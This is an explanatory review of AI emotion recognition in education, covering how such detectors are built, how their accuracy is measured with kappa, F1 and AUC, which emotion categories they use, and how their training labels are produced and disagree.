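# Emotion Recognition by AI in Education: Accuracy, Categories and the Claim to Understand Learners

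## What emotion recognition in education is and how its accuracy is measured

Emotion recognition in education is the use of software to infer what a student feels while learning, such as boredom, confusion, frustration or absorption. The software draws on outward signs such as facial movements, mouse clicks, heart rate or written answers. Researchers call this range of feelings *affect*, including states like confusion that are partly about thinking, and they call a program that infers them an *affect detector*. The detector's output goes either to the teaching software, which may change the next exercise, or to a teacher, who may see a chart of the class's mood.

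### Where the systems run and why schools want them

Tutoring software can detect emotions without a camera because it already records each answer and pause. *DASKT* (2025), a paper on predicting students' answers, describes a detector that converts log files from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, into confidence levels for frustration, concentration, boredom and confusion. Herold (2018), in *How (and Why) Ed-Tech Companies Are Tracking Students’ Feelings*, reported that researchers had collected the clicks and keystrokes of 200,000 students on Algebra Nation, a free mathematics video platform, to train the platform to pinpoint their emotions. One Florida eighth-grader had used it all school year without knowing this.

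In online lessons, emotion recognition can also use the student's own camera. CNN (2021) described 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong product that measures points on students' faces while they do tests and homework at home. Its founder, Viola Lam, said it could make the virtual classroom as good as the real one or better. Intel and Classroom Technologies built a system for online classes that is meant to warn teachers when students are bored or confused. According to Privacy International's *Psychologist-trained emotion detection software*, it was trained on videos of real classes that psychologists had labelled.

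Physical classrooms are the hardest setting because one camera has to follow many small, turning, half-hidden faces. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, tested a system in three Vietnamese schools that detects up to 50 faces at once. Researchers in Singapore are developing EmoSense, which combines face analysis with students' own reports of how they feel. By June 2026, more than 50 pupils aged 10 to 15 had tried it outside their schools (NTU Singapore, *Local AI Technology Makes Student Emotions Visible, Helping Teachers Refine Teaching Strategies*, 2026). Some classroom monitoring does not identify emotions. Several Chinese universities, for example, use AI to count attendance and raised heads, according to Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026).

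Educators' interest in emotion recognition comes from research linking emotion to learning. *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) dates serious attention to the subject to a 1998 meeting of the American Educational Research Association. Much of the theory behind today's systems comes from the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun, whose control-value theory ties students' emotions to how much control they feel over a task and how much the task matters. Yuvaraj, Mittal and colleagues (2025) infer in *Affective Computing for Learning in Education*, a review of 175 studies, that a change in either can change the emotion.

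It is easier to show that emotions and grades are linked than to show which affects the other. *Integrating artificial intelligence to assess emotions in learning environments* (2024), a review of 41 studies, associates relief and satisfaction with higher grades and frustration with lower ones. But all 41 studies either measured students at a single point in time or used databases. Students who are doing well have good reason to feel relieved, and a single measurement cannot distinguish this from an effect of relief on grades.

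Class size is the other motive. Alwyn Lee, who leads the EmoSense project, told NTU Singapore that a teacher with 30 to 40 students cannot accurately observe every student's emotional responses, and that what the teacher notices depends on things like where a student sits and how expressive their face is. A camera can help with differences in where students sit, but an inexpressive face gives face-reading software as little information as it gives the teacher, which may be one reason to ask students about their emotions as well.

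### Origin of the field

In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, Rosalind Picard named the field and defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One example is an imaginary computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's playing, face and other bodily changes. It offers harder exercises if the pupil is pleased and playing well, and slows down and gives encouragement if it detects frustration and many errors. Picard then added a harder case, in which the pupil shows distress but makes no mistakes. The cause might be a moving requiem, a stuck piano key or a need for more information, and each calls for a different response.

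Picard's book of the same title followed in 1997, and researchers soon built the idea into working tutors. The best known is AutoTutor, in which an animated character teaches by conversation. D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, including Picard, described a version in 2008 that monitors the dialogue and the learner's posture and face for boredom, confusion, frustration and engagement, four of the states that researchers now call learning-centred. The program uses the detected state to help choose what to say next.

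### The chain from category to action

The designers of systems as different as AutoTutor and a classroom camera have to build the same sequence of steps, and a mistake in an early step carries into the later ones. They choose the emotion *categories*. People or other programs assign these categories as *labels* to segments of recorded student activity. A camera, sensor or log file supplies the *signal*. A *model* learns from the labelled examples to predict the category from the signal, and then produces a *score* for new students. Finally, a teacher or program takes some *action* based on the score.

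The Vietnamese classroom system shows all six steps. Nguyen and colleagues chose seven categories: happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and neutral. They did not include boredom, confusion or frustration. A neural network proposed an emotion label for each face, and educational psychologists reviewed the proposals using the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial muscle movements. The system uses video from several cameras. One small network finds the faces and another sorts each face into a category, with a reported accuracy of 84.3%.

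To calculate the score, the software counts how often each emotion appears, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and smooths the total over time. Cut-off points then sort the total into four classroom states: active participation, attentive listening, passive presence and disengaged. The team reports 88% accuracy against human labels for five-minute stretches of video. Acting on the result is left to the teacher, who might respond to a rise in sad or angry faces by pausing to check that students understand.

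The scoring method weakens these figures. It gives neutral faces a weight of 0.5, happy faces 0.7 and angry faces 0.85, so the score rises when a neutral class becomes either happy or angry. The paper also gives two contradictory sets of cut-offs, with a score above 0.64 meaning active participation in one and disengagement in the other. The system clearly illustrates how the parts fit together, but its 88% figure is weak evidence of how well they work.

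### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether repeated or independent measurements agree. *Validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how far their experts agreed on the emotions in the same video segments. They scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they take this to ensure the reliability of their *ground truth*, the labels that count as correct when researchers score a detector. The score does support the labels' reliability, but it does not establish that the students felt the emotions the experts chose. Two experts who both read a lowered brow as anger will agree with each other, and both will be wrong about a pupil who is thinking hard. Agreement still matters, because if experts contradict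 each other about the same face, at least one of them is wrong.

Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the students themselves. Yuvaraj and colleagues found that questionnaires remain the most popular way to measure affect in education research, but students may not know what they feel or may not want to admit it. This problem affects every accuracy figure in the rest of this section, because each one measures how often a detector matches its labels and can be no more valid than those labels.

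### Measures of accuracy

The common measures of accuracy can give very different results for the same detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector makes 4,000 readings of students in a class, and the student is frustrated in 200 of them. That 5% share is the *base rate* of frustration. The detector flags 70% of the frustrated readings, giving 140 correct alerts and 60 misses. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 3,800, giving 760 false alarms and 3,040 readings correctly left unflagged.

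*Accuracy* is the share of all readings that the detector gets right, here 3,180 out of 4,000, or 79.5%. A program that never reports frustration would be useless, but it would be right 95% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little without a base rate. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) reports 93.3% accuracy in recognising emotions, but its abstract gives no base rate.

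*Precision* is the share of alerts that are right. Here it is 140 out of 900, about 16%, so roughly five alerts in six would send the teacher to a student who is not frustrated. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 70%. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times precision \times recall}{precision + recall} \approx 0.25$$

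*Cohen's kappa* corrects for lucky agreement. *Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes* (2020) gives the standard formula, in which $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.795. The detector flags 22.5% of readings, and 5% are truly frustrated. If it flagged readings at random, it would correctly report frustration in 0.225 × 0.05, or about 1.1% of readings, and correctly report no frustration in 0.775 × 0.95, or about 73.6%. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the two, 0.7475. Kappa is (0.795 − 0.7475) / (1 − 0.7475), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than guessing. *Beyond Literacy* (2026), a study that uses kappa to judge predictions, notes that a negative value means worse than guessing.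 The program that never reports frustration has a kappa of 0.

The invented detector's main fault is that it raises 900 alerts for 200 real cases. Bosch and Paquette (2018), in *Metrics for Discrete Student Models*, found such over-prediction relatively common in published models of students' affect and behaviour. It limits how high kappa can go, so even if the 900 alerts had included every frustrated reading, kappa could not have passed 0.31. Over-prediction also raises the F1 that a detector can get by chance. Flagging 900 readings at random would give an F1 of about 0.08, and flagging all 4,000 would give about 0.10, so the detector's F1 of 0.25 is less impressive than it looks. If F1 is rescaled so that random flagging at the same rate scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1, the detector's 0.25 becomes 0.19, the same as its kappa. Bosch and Paquette show that F1 rescaled this way is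 equivalent to kappa.

All of these measures depend on where the designer sets the threshold for an alert, but *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Most detectors produce a graded score, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen frustrated reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reading without frustration, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the invented detector can only answer yes or no, its AUC is 0.75. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated marking, repeats a widely used scale on which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", so a detector can have an acceptable AUC even though five in six of its alerts are wrong.

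AUC also stays the same when the base rate changes, so it is useful for comparing detectors across classes but doesn't reflect what a teacher would experience. The right-hand column below shows the same detector, with the same 70% and 20% rates, in a class where a quarter of the readings come from frustrated students.

| Measure | Detector, 5% frustrated | Program that never reports frustration, 5% frustrated | Detector, 25% frustrated |
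|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 16% | none (no alerts) | 54% |
| Recall | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The detector's accuracy is slightly lower in the class where it is far more useful. Which measure matters most depends on what happens after an alert. If tutoring software only offers a hint, a false alarm does little harm and failing to flag a student may do more, so recall matters more. If the alert goes into a student's record, precision matters more.

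### The claim of deeper understanding

People who build and study these systems often promise more than correct alerts. The 2024 review of 41 studies, *Integrating artificial intelligence to assess emotions in learning environments*, says that AI "enables a deeper understanding of each student's needs". Ranjan Kumar, chief executive of Entropik, which sells emotion analysis, described education as "connecting with students on a deeper level" when announcing a deal with an online-learning company (Entropik, 2025). Reviewers can be more guarded. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition for Improving Teaching-Learning Process* (2024), which covers 22 studies of face-to-face classes, reports benefits from most of them but still describes reliable automatic recognition as an unsolved problem.

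A system that claims to understand learners needs more than a high kappa. Its labels have to be true of the student and help the teacher find the reason for the feeling. A requiem and a stuck key could both distress Picard's piano pupil, and a perfectly accurate detector would give the same label in both cases.

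## Which emotions the systems try to name

A detector can assign only the emotions on its list. If the designers leave out boredom, the detector will label a bored student as sad, neutral or whatever else on the list looks closest, and more training examples will not help. Designers have drawn their lists from several accounts of emotion, which differ on what students feel and how to describe a feeling.

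### Basic emotions and learning-centred states

The most familiar list is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger and fear. Ekman and Wallace Friesen linked each one to a pattern of movements in their Facial Action Coding System. Most face-reading software uses this list, so classroom projects often start from it and use the results to draw conclusions about learning. The Vietnamese classroom system, for example, turns counts of happy and angry faces into an engagement score. Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark*, object that this kind of conversion is ambiguous, because a student may look happy from enjoying the lesson or from watching something funny.

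Researchers working on AutoTutor, a conversational tutoring program, doubted that students feel much disgust or fear while studying. *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments* (McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues, 2007) summarises an *emote-aloud* study, in which college students said aloud what they were feeling while AutoTutor taught them computer literacy. The researchers first gave the students a list of emotions with definitions, which combined basic emotions such as anger and disgust with five states thought to belong to learning: boredom, confusion, curiosity, frustration and *eureka*, the moment of sudden insight. The five learning states made up 91% of the reports and the basic emotions 9%.

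These percentages come from 215 reports by seven students, about 31 each, so one or two easily frustrated people could have shifted them substantially. The list probably affected the reports too, since it had no entry for absorbed concentration. Absorbed students are also unlikely to stop and report it.

The results also made the two kinds of emotion harder to separate. Students rarely reported curiosity, and they often confused eureka with delight at a correct answer or surprise at the tutor's feedback. The researchers therefore replaced curiosity and eureka with delight and surprise. Surprise is one of Ekman's six emotions, and delight is hard to tell apart from happiness, which is another. The final list was boredom, confusion, delight, flow, frustration and surprise. Flow here means absorbed engagement, which many later researchers call engaged concentration.

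How often a state appears also depends on when researchers ask about it. McDaniel and colleagues recorded 28 students using AutoTutor, and the students, their peers and trained judges labelled the videos. When the video paused every 20 seconds for a judgement, neutral was the most common label, at 37%, and delight, frustration and surprise together made up less than 7%. When the judges chose their own moments to stop the video, confusion rose from 21% to 38%, and delight and frustration reached 19% each. Students in an emote-aloud study also choose when to report a feeling, so they probably over-report the ones that are easiest to notice.

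Later work with many more learners supports only part of the original result. *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) pooled 24 studies of 1,740 people in five countries who were learning with technology. Engagement was frequent across the studies. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were consistently rare, as expected from the emote-aloud study, but so were delight and surprise. Boredom, confusion and happiness were moderately frequent, and their rates differed widely between studies. Who judged the emotions and whether students were in a classroom or a laboratory explained more of the variation than how long students spent learning or whether the software was advanced.

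Learning-centred states are a better starting point for tutoring software than Ekman's six basic emotions, mainly because they include concentration, boredom and confusion. But how often an emotion occurs is a poor guide to its importance. Anxiety was consistently rare in the studies D'Mello pooled, yet a student who is seldom anxious during a practice session may be very anxious about the exam.

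### Valence, arousal and what an emotion is about

Some researchers rate emotions on scales instead of naming them. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* from deactivated to activated. These two numbers can record gradual changes that a list of categories would miss, but they can be similar for very different feelings. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant and activating, and boredom and hopelessness are both unpleasant and deactivating.

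In *Control-Value Theory*, Pekrun (2024) adds a third dimension, *object focus*, which is what the emotion is about. *Achievement emotions* concern either a learning activity or its outcome. A student can feel enjoyment or boredom while doing a task, hope or anxiety about a future result, and pride or shame about a past one.

These emotions depend on the student's judgements of control and value, which can be about a result as well as a task. The table lists the theory's predictions for six emotions.

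| Emotion | What it is about | Control | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | The current task | Enough to master the task | Positive |
| Anger | The current task | Low, because of an obstacle the student cannot manage | High |
| Boredom | The current task | Too high or too low for the task | Lacking |
| Hope | A future result | Uncertain, with attention on success | High |
| Anxiety | A future result | Uncertain, with attention on failure | High |
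| Hopelessness | A future result | Failure seems certain | High |

The theory is more exact about anxiety, whose strength depends on how likely failure seems multiplied by how bad it would be. A student who is sure of passing, or who does not care, therefore feels little anxiety. Once failure seems unavoidable, hopelessness replaces anxiety.

A student who sees no value in a task can be bored because it is too easy or because it is too hard. Harder exercises would help only the student who finds it too easy, so a teacher might want to know the judgements behind the boredom.

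The 2006 version of Pekrun's theory predicted that students who felt more in control would be angrier during learning. Studies consistently found the opposite, and Pekrun and colleagues eventually reversed the prediction. They also found that a student's enjoyment or anxiety in mathematics is almost uncorrelated with the same emotion in language classes. A system that builds an emotional profile of a student from mathematics software should therefore not assume that the profile holds in English classes.

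Control and value are hard to detect because they are thoughts. Pekrun's group measures achievement emotions with questionnaires, which let students say what a feeling is about. A camera might pick up tension in a student's face, but that tension could come from the problem on the screen or from tomorrow's exam.

### Why confusion is not simply bad

Pekrun classifies confusion as an unpleasant *epistemic* emotion, one triggered by information that does not fit together. But unpleasant emotions are not always bad for learning. McDaniel and colleagues cite earlier AutoTutor research in which confusion and flow were associated with greater learning, and boredom with less.

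*Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2012) proposes that engaged students become confused when they run into a contradiction or an obstacle. Engagement returns if they work it out, but if they stay stuck, confusion turns into frustration and eventually boredom. A confused student may therefore be about to learn something or about to give up. A system that deducts points for every confused face would score a challenging lesson below an easy one that taught nothing.

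Other researchers have tried to build this distinction into the categories. *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?* describes some work that separates productive from hopeless confusion, and other work that merges confusion and frustration into one state, "confrustion", because the two overlap. Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effect of an emotion may depend on what the student does while feeling it.

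The evidence for the full sequence is weaker than its influence suggests. D'Mello and Graesser tested it in two studies of undergraduates, who each spent about half an hour with a computer tutor and afterwards judged what they had felt at about 110 points in the session. They reported that students moved back and forth between engagement and confusion, confusion and frustration, and frustration and boredom. To decide whether a move from state A to state B was more common than chance, they used a statistic called *L*:

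$$L(A \to B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

Here $P(B)$ is how often B occurs overall and $P(B \mid A)$ is how often it comes straight after A. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, and researchers took a value of 0 to mean that B follows A as often as expected by chance. *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, by Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, showed that 0 is not the chance value in studies that leave out cases where a student stays in the same state, as D'Mello and Graesser's did.

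A case with four states, each making up a quarter of the record, shows why. If a student in state A always has to move to a different state, and does so at random, the next state will be B a third of the time. L is then (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), or about 0.11, by chance alone. For *n* states the chance value is $1/(n-1)^2$. In D'Mello and Graesser's first study, the move from confusion to frustration had an L of 0.060. They took this as evidence for the model, but the move was rarer than chance would predict. The same correction reverses six of the other ten significant results in the two studies.

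Karumbaiah and colleagues then re-analysed 12 datasets from the United States and the Philippines with the corrected method. Across all 12, the only move more common than chance was from engagement to confusion. Confused students were no more likely than chance to return to engagement, and less likely than chance to become frustrated. In the American data alone, the return from confusion to engagement was slightly more common than chance, while no move was more common than chance in the Philippine data.

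Software should therefore not treat a confused student as someone on the way to frustration. But the re-analysis may also have missed some real changes, because much of its data came from observers who walked round a classroom looking at one student after another. In one of the Philippine datasets, they returned to each student only every 200 seconds. Research cited in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning* (Khan, Abedi and Colella, 2022) suggests that learners change state every ten seconds to a minute. A student could be confused for 30 seconds, solve the problem and be back at work before the next visit, and the observer would record engagement both times. Karumbaiah and colleagues themselves ask whether such widely spaced observations explain part of the difference.

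The argument against scoring confusion as bad requires only that some confused students go on to work the problem out, not that the whole model is right. How long the confusion lasts may help to identify these students. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* examines whether the duration of each state varies with students' interest and their confidence in their own abilities.

### What datasets mean by engagement

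Schools most often want to measure engagement, but the word has no settled meaning. Education researchers usually divide it into behaviour, such as attending and staying on task; emotion, such as excitement; and thinking, such as a willingness to take on difficult work. Khan and colleagues reviewed 30 datasets built to train engagement detectors for online learning. Most had labels for engagement as a whole, with no explanation of what it consisted of. Others had labels for only one component, and very few used a scale that psychologists had validated.

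The way datasets define engagement can be odd. In one, the lowest engagement score means that the software found no face in the picture. Another counts students as engaged if their minds are not wandering. A third divides the valence and arousal scales into regions and treats these as five levels of engagement. Engagement scales have two to six points or use continuous values, and a single label may cover one video frame or a whole session. The people labelling one dataset received no guidance on what "engagement" meant.

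The best-known video datasets differ just as much.

| Dataset | Video clips and students | Categories | Place of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE | 9,068 clips, 112 students, online | Boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, each rated from very low to very high | One of four separate ratings |
| EngageWild | 195 clips, 78 students, online | Four levels, from completely disengaged to highly engaged | The only thing rated, on the basis of behaviour |
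| OL-SFED | 1,274 clips, 82 students, online | Enjoyment, confusion, fatigue, distraction, neutral | Not a category |
| RAER | 2,649 clips, 136 students, in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories | Enjoyment, confusion, fatigue, distraction, neutrality | Everything except distraction |

A student frowning over a difficult proof counts as confused, and therefore engaged, in RAER, the dataset Zhao and colleagues built. DAiSEE's labellers could rate the same student high on both confusion and engagement. An observer using BROMP, a protocol for recording students' emotions and behaviour in class, would have to choose between confusion and engaged concentration. A student half asleep over a book counts as fatigued in RAER, and therefore also as engaged. Two companies that each advertise a detector as 90% accurate at recognising engagement may have measured different things.

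The names also affect how common a state appears to be. RAER has no category for concentration, and its labellers called 65% of clips neutral. In the datasets that Karumbaiah and colleagues re-analysed, observers recorded engaged concentration in 37% to 78% of cases on average. A student reading quietly could fit either description, so the choice of names probably explains much of the difference. Confusion made up 1.4% of the RAER clips, but in the re-analysed data it ranged from under 1% in an American classroom to 52% among Philippine high-school students using a tutor on scatterplots. Differences in the students' work probably explain much of that range.

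### One label for each interval

Most systems assign only one category to each stretch of activity, often 20 seconds long. *Says Who?* criticises measures that assume students feel one emotion at a time and either have it or don't. Few self-report studies ask how strong students' feelings are, and few methods can record a student as both focused and bored, or both confused and happy. DAiSEE is a partial exception, since it rates four states separately and by degree.

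Gutica and Conati (2013), in *Student Emotions with an Edu-Game*, filmed 15 pupils aged 11 or 12 playing Heroes of Math Island, a mathematics game, and divided the film into 1,082 intervals of 20 seconds. For each interval, two judges could mark any number of emotions from a list of 12, plus neutral. One judge marked more than one emotion in 54% of intervals and the other in 52%, so a single label would have left out at least one emotion about half the time.

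One judge saw engaged concentration in 84% of intervals and confusion or hesitancy in 26%, so that judge must have seen both in at least 10% of intervals. A system that could report only one of the two would misdescribe those intervals. The longer list also included confidence, which AutoTutor's researchers had left out. It was the second most reported emotion overall, although one judge saw it twice as often as the other.

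The study was small, and the judges' agreement on how many emotions an interval contained was no better than chance. When Gutica and Conati reduced each interval to one emotion, as other researchers do, the judges' kappa was 0.68, which researchers generally consider good. But the method of reduction raised the kappa, because wherever the judges had marked an emotion in common, that emotion became the label for both and their other choices were ignored.

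Asking students to rate their own emotions can show which feelings they have at the same time and how strong each one is. Mukhopadhyay, Mazumder and Das (2026), in *When Teachers Smile or Frown*, had 78 pupils at a school in West Bengal rate their joy, interest, hopelessness, boredom and anxiety on seven-point scales before and after a short video lesson. They grouped the pupils by their combination of ratings and found three profiles, which they called enthusiastic, demotivated and vulnerable. Earlier studies they cite found mixed profiles, including students who were happy but bored. Two sets of ratings cannot track changes during the lesson, and asking more often would interrupt it. A rating also doesn't show what the feeling is about unless the question specifies it.

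## How training data are labelled with emotions

Before software can learn to recognise boredom, someone has to mark the moments when students were bored. Researchers have given this job to the students themselves, other students, trained judges who watch video, classroom observers and paid online workers. Some researchers now give part of it to AI models. Each kind of labeller works from different evidence.

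| Labeller | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | Their own feeling and often its cause | Feelings they did not notice, have forgotten or would rather not admit |
| Another student watching a recording | The learner's face and screen | The learner's thoughts, and subtle expressions |
| A trained judge watching a recording | The same, with practice in reading facial movements and the option to replay | The learner's thoughts, and anything off camera |
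| An observer in the classroom | Face, posture, speech, screen, neighbours and teacher | The learner's thoughts, and whatever happens while the observer watches someone else |
| An online crowd worker | A few seconds of webcam video | The learner's thoughts, the screen, and what came before and after |

### How far labellers agree

Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, had four people label each of the 28 AutoTutor sessions that McDaniel and colleagues later used. The learners were undergraduates who spent 32 minutes answering the tutor's questions about hardware, operating systems or the internet. Immediately afterwards, each learner watched a recording of their own face and screen and labelled what they had felt. A week later, they labelled the recording of another student who had studied the same topic. Two research assistants,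 trained in the Facial Action Coding System and in how tutoring conversations work, separately labelled all the sessions.

The video stopped every 20 seconds, and all four labellers judged it at each stop, choosing from AutoTutor's six states or neutral. They could also pause it themselves to label an emotion between stops. If they saw several emotions, they marked which was strongest. The table gives Cohen's kappa for every pair of labellers.

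| Pair | All judgements | Fixed 20-second stops | Moments the labellers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and first judge | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and second judge | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and first judge | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Peer and second judge | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| The two judges | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Peers' labels matched learners' own reports of their emotions only slightly more often than chance. The trained judges did better, but their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was more than twice their agreement with the learners. Software trained on the judges' labels would therefore learn to reproduce those labels, which often differed from the learners' own reports.

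### Why the obvious moments agree

At fixed stopping points in a video, the student's face usually shows little. People who choose where to stop do so because something has happened on the face, which is why confusion, delight and frustration were so much more common at those moments. Two people who both notice a grin or a deep frown tend to give it the same label.

Such moments are rare. Each pair of labellers had between 78 and 180 of them to compare, whereas there were about 2,500 fixed stops. Even at these moments, the learners' own labels matched the judges' poorly, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.24.

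Dataset builders commonly keep only the clips on which labellers agree. This makes the labels more reliable, but it favours obvious moments and removes most of the quiet ones that make up ordinary studying. A detector can then score well on the dataset despite having little training on the moments it will most often have to classify.

Even moments on which both judges agreed are hard to label outside the session. In *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard cut eight-second clips around such moments in ten of the AutoTutor recordings and showed them in random order to three new coders. The coders matched the judges' labels on 38%, 50% and 39% of the clips. They agreed with the judges on more than 80% of the clips of delight, but did worst on frustration and confusion, the states a tutor most needs to notice.

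The new coders' kappas against the judges' labels were 0.25, 0.38 and 0.28, all above the chance level of zero. Hoque and colleagues describe the coders' performance as worse than chance because guessing each label as often as the judges had used it would match 51% of the time, but kappa takes into account that the coders used the labels in different proportions from the judges. The coders' kappas were still much lower than the judges' own 0.71. The judges had watched whole sessions, so they knew what the tutor had just said and how each student normally looked. The new coders saw eight seconds of a stranger's face, which is about as much as many face-reading programs are given. Hoque and colleagues do not report how much training the new coders had, and inexperience may explain some of the drop.

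### How reliable self-reports are

Graesser and colleagues could not say whether the learner's or the expert's label should count as correct, and suggested that a combination of the two might be easiest to defend. The argument for using learners' own labels is that only they have access to the feeling. But students may misjudge or hide what they feel, or click any answer to dismiss the question.

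Students also use the words differently. In *La Mort du Chercheur*, Wixon, Allessio and colleagues (2015) gave 81 Californian seventh-graders stickers with ten emotion words and eight cartoon faces. The pupils placed them on a chart with one axis from "sleepy" to "hyper" and another from "bad" to "great". The researchers converted the positions to scales from −3 to +3.

The pupils mostly agreed with the researchers about which emotions were pleasant, but not about how energetic they were. The researchers had expected "frustrated", "angry" and "anxious" to be rated near the hyper end of the scale, but the pupils' average ratings for all three were close to the middle. "Anxious" had the widest spread of any word on this scale, with a standard deviation of 1.78 points, so some pupils must have thought of anxiety as agitated and others as subdued. Researchers sometimes suggest using faces instead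 of words with children, but this hardly reduced the disagreement, with an average standard deviation of 1.18 for faces and 1.20 for words.

The pupils were not feeling these emotions at the time, so the exercise tested their vocabulary, not how they would report their emotions in a real lesson. Vocabulary still affects the training data, because if two children mean different things by "frustrated", a detector trained on their reports gets one label for two feelings.

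*Says Who?* compares self-reports with observers' labels for 124 middle-school pupils who played Crystal Island, a science mystery game, over two days. A character in the game texted the pupils at certain milestones to ask how they felt, while two trained observers in the room recorded how they appeared to feel. The two methods produced very different results for the same lessons.

| State | Share of pupils' own reports | Share of observers' labels |
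|---|---|---|
| Focused | 28.9% | 82.2% |
| Bored | 31.7% | 4.7% |
| Happy or delighted | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Confused | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Frustrated | 7.6% | 5.1% |

Some of the gap comes from timing. Pupils answered the game's question mostly at milestones, when they had just finished something, while the observers watched throughout. But *Says Who?* suggests that both labels can be right. A pupil with no interest in microbiology may feel bored but still get on with the work and look focused.

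The researchers trained one set of detectors on the pupils' reports and another on the observers' labels, and ran both on the same 15,964 clips of play. The outputs were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.09 for boredom, 0.01 for confusion and 0.24 for happiness, the highest. Both boredom detectors still picked up something real. Pupils with high scores on the self-report version tended to have less confidence in their own ability, while those with high scores on the observer version tended to learn less, although only 46 pupils had usable data on learning. A product sold as a "boredom detector" could be trained on either kind of label.

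Asking students to name an emotion interrupts the lesson and can change the body's response to that emotion. *Says Who?* cites an earlier study in which students were so uncomfortable labelling videos of themselves that the researchers had to abandon the procedure.

### Observers in the classroom

The best-known protocol for live observation is BROMP, whose labels have trained many of the detectors that analyse students' clicks. The *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, by Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, describes roughly the following procedure.

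1. At the start of the lesson, the observer enters the students' login names in a phone app, in the order in which they will watch them. The fixed order stops the observer from drifting towards whoever is most interesting.
2. The observer stands diagonally behind the first student and watches in side glances, trying to look bored. They take in the student's face, posture, speech and screen, and what the teacher and neighbours are doing.
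3. They record the first behaviour and the first emotion they see, as two separate labels. The usual behaviours are on task, on-task conversation, off task and *gaming the system*, which means exploiting the software to move ahead without learning. The usual emotions are boredom, confusion, engaged concentration and frustration.
4. They have up to 20 seconds. If they still cannot decide, or the student notices them, they enter a question mark.
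5. They move to the next student, and start again from the top of the list when they reach the end.

The app records the time of each label, so researchers can match it to what the student was doing in the software at that moment.

A new observer has to pass a test before using the protocol. After reading the manual and shadowing a certified trainer, the trainee labels the same students as the trainer at the same instant, ideally at least 60 times. Trainees pass if their agreement with the trainer, measured by kappa, reaches 0.6 for behaviour and, separately, for emotion. Many need several attempts, though some finish the process in a day. The University of Pennsylvania lists certification in seven countries, including India, China and Norway.

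A kappa of 0.6 is much higher than the 0.31 that AutoTutor's judges reached at fixed stops, and some of the improvement is probably real. Classroom observers see the whole situation, and in the developers' experience, observers agree less when they concentrate on single cues such as the face. But the test also excludes any observation for which either person enters a question mark, so kappa describes only the students whom both people felt able to read.

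The threshold shows only that a trainee agrees with the trainer. Ocumpaugh and colleagues consider a gold standard for emotions impossible, and they warn that training observers until they always agree can bias the labels towards one category when the behaviour is ambiguous.

The manual's examples show how much coders must still rely on judgement. A student who is concentrating may scowl, frustrated people often smile, and a yawn may mean only that a student is tired. Coders normally label a pupil who ignores the lesson but is absorbed in doodling as both "engaged concentration" and "off task". Anyone who uses the emotion labels without the behaviour labels will count that pupil as engaged in learning.

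### What changes when an observer walks in

Students may act differently when an unfamiliar adult is in the room. In *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect*, Liu, Gurung and colleagues tested this with log files from the online mathematics platform ASSISTments. They compared the same middle-school students on days with and without visits from BROMP observers. Because nobody had watched the students on the days without visits, the researchers inferred emotions on all days with detectors that used only the log files.

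On observed days, the median share of a student's work spent concentrating rose from 83% to 86%, though this was only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests. The fall in frustration, from an average of 0.8% to 0.4%, was significant. Students also spent less time off task and gamed the system less. Boredom and confusion did not change overall.

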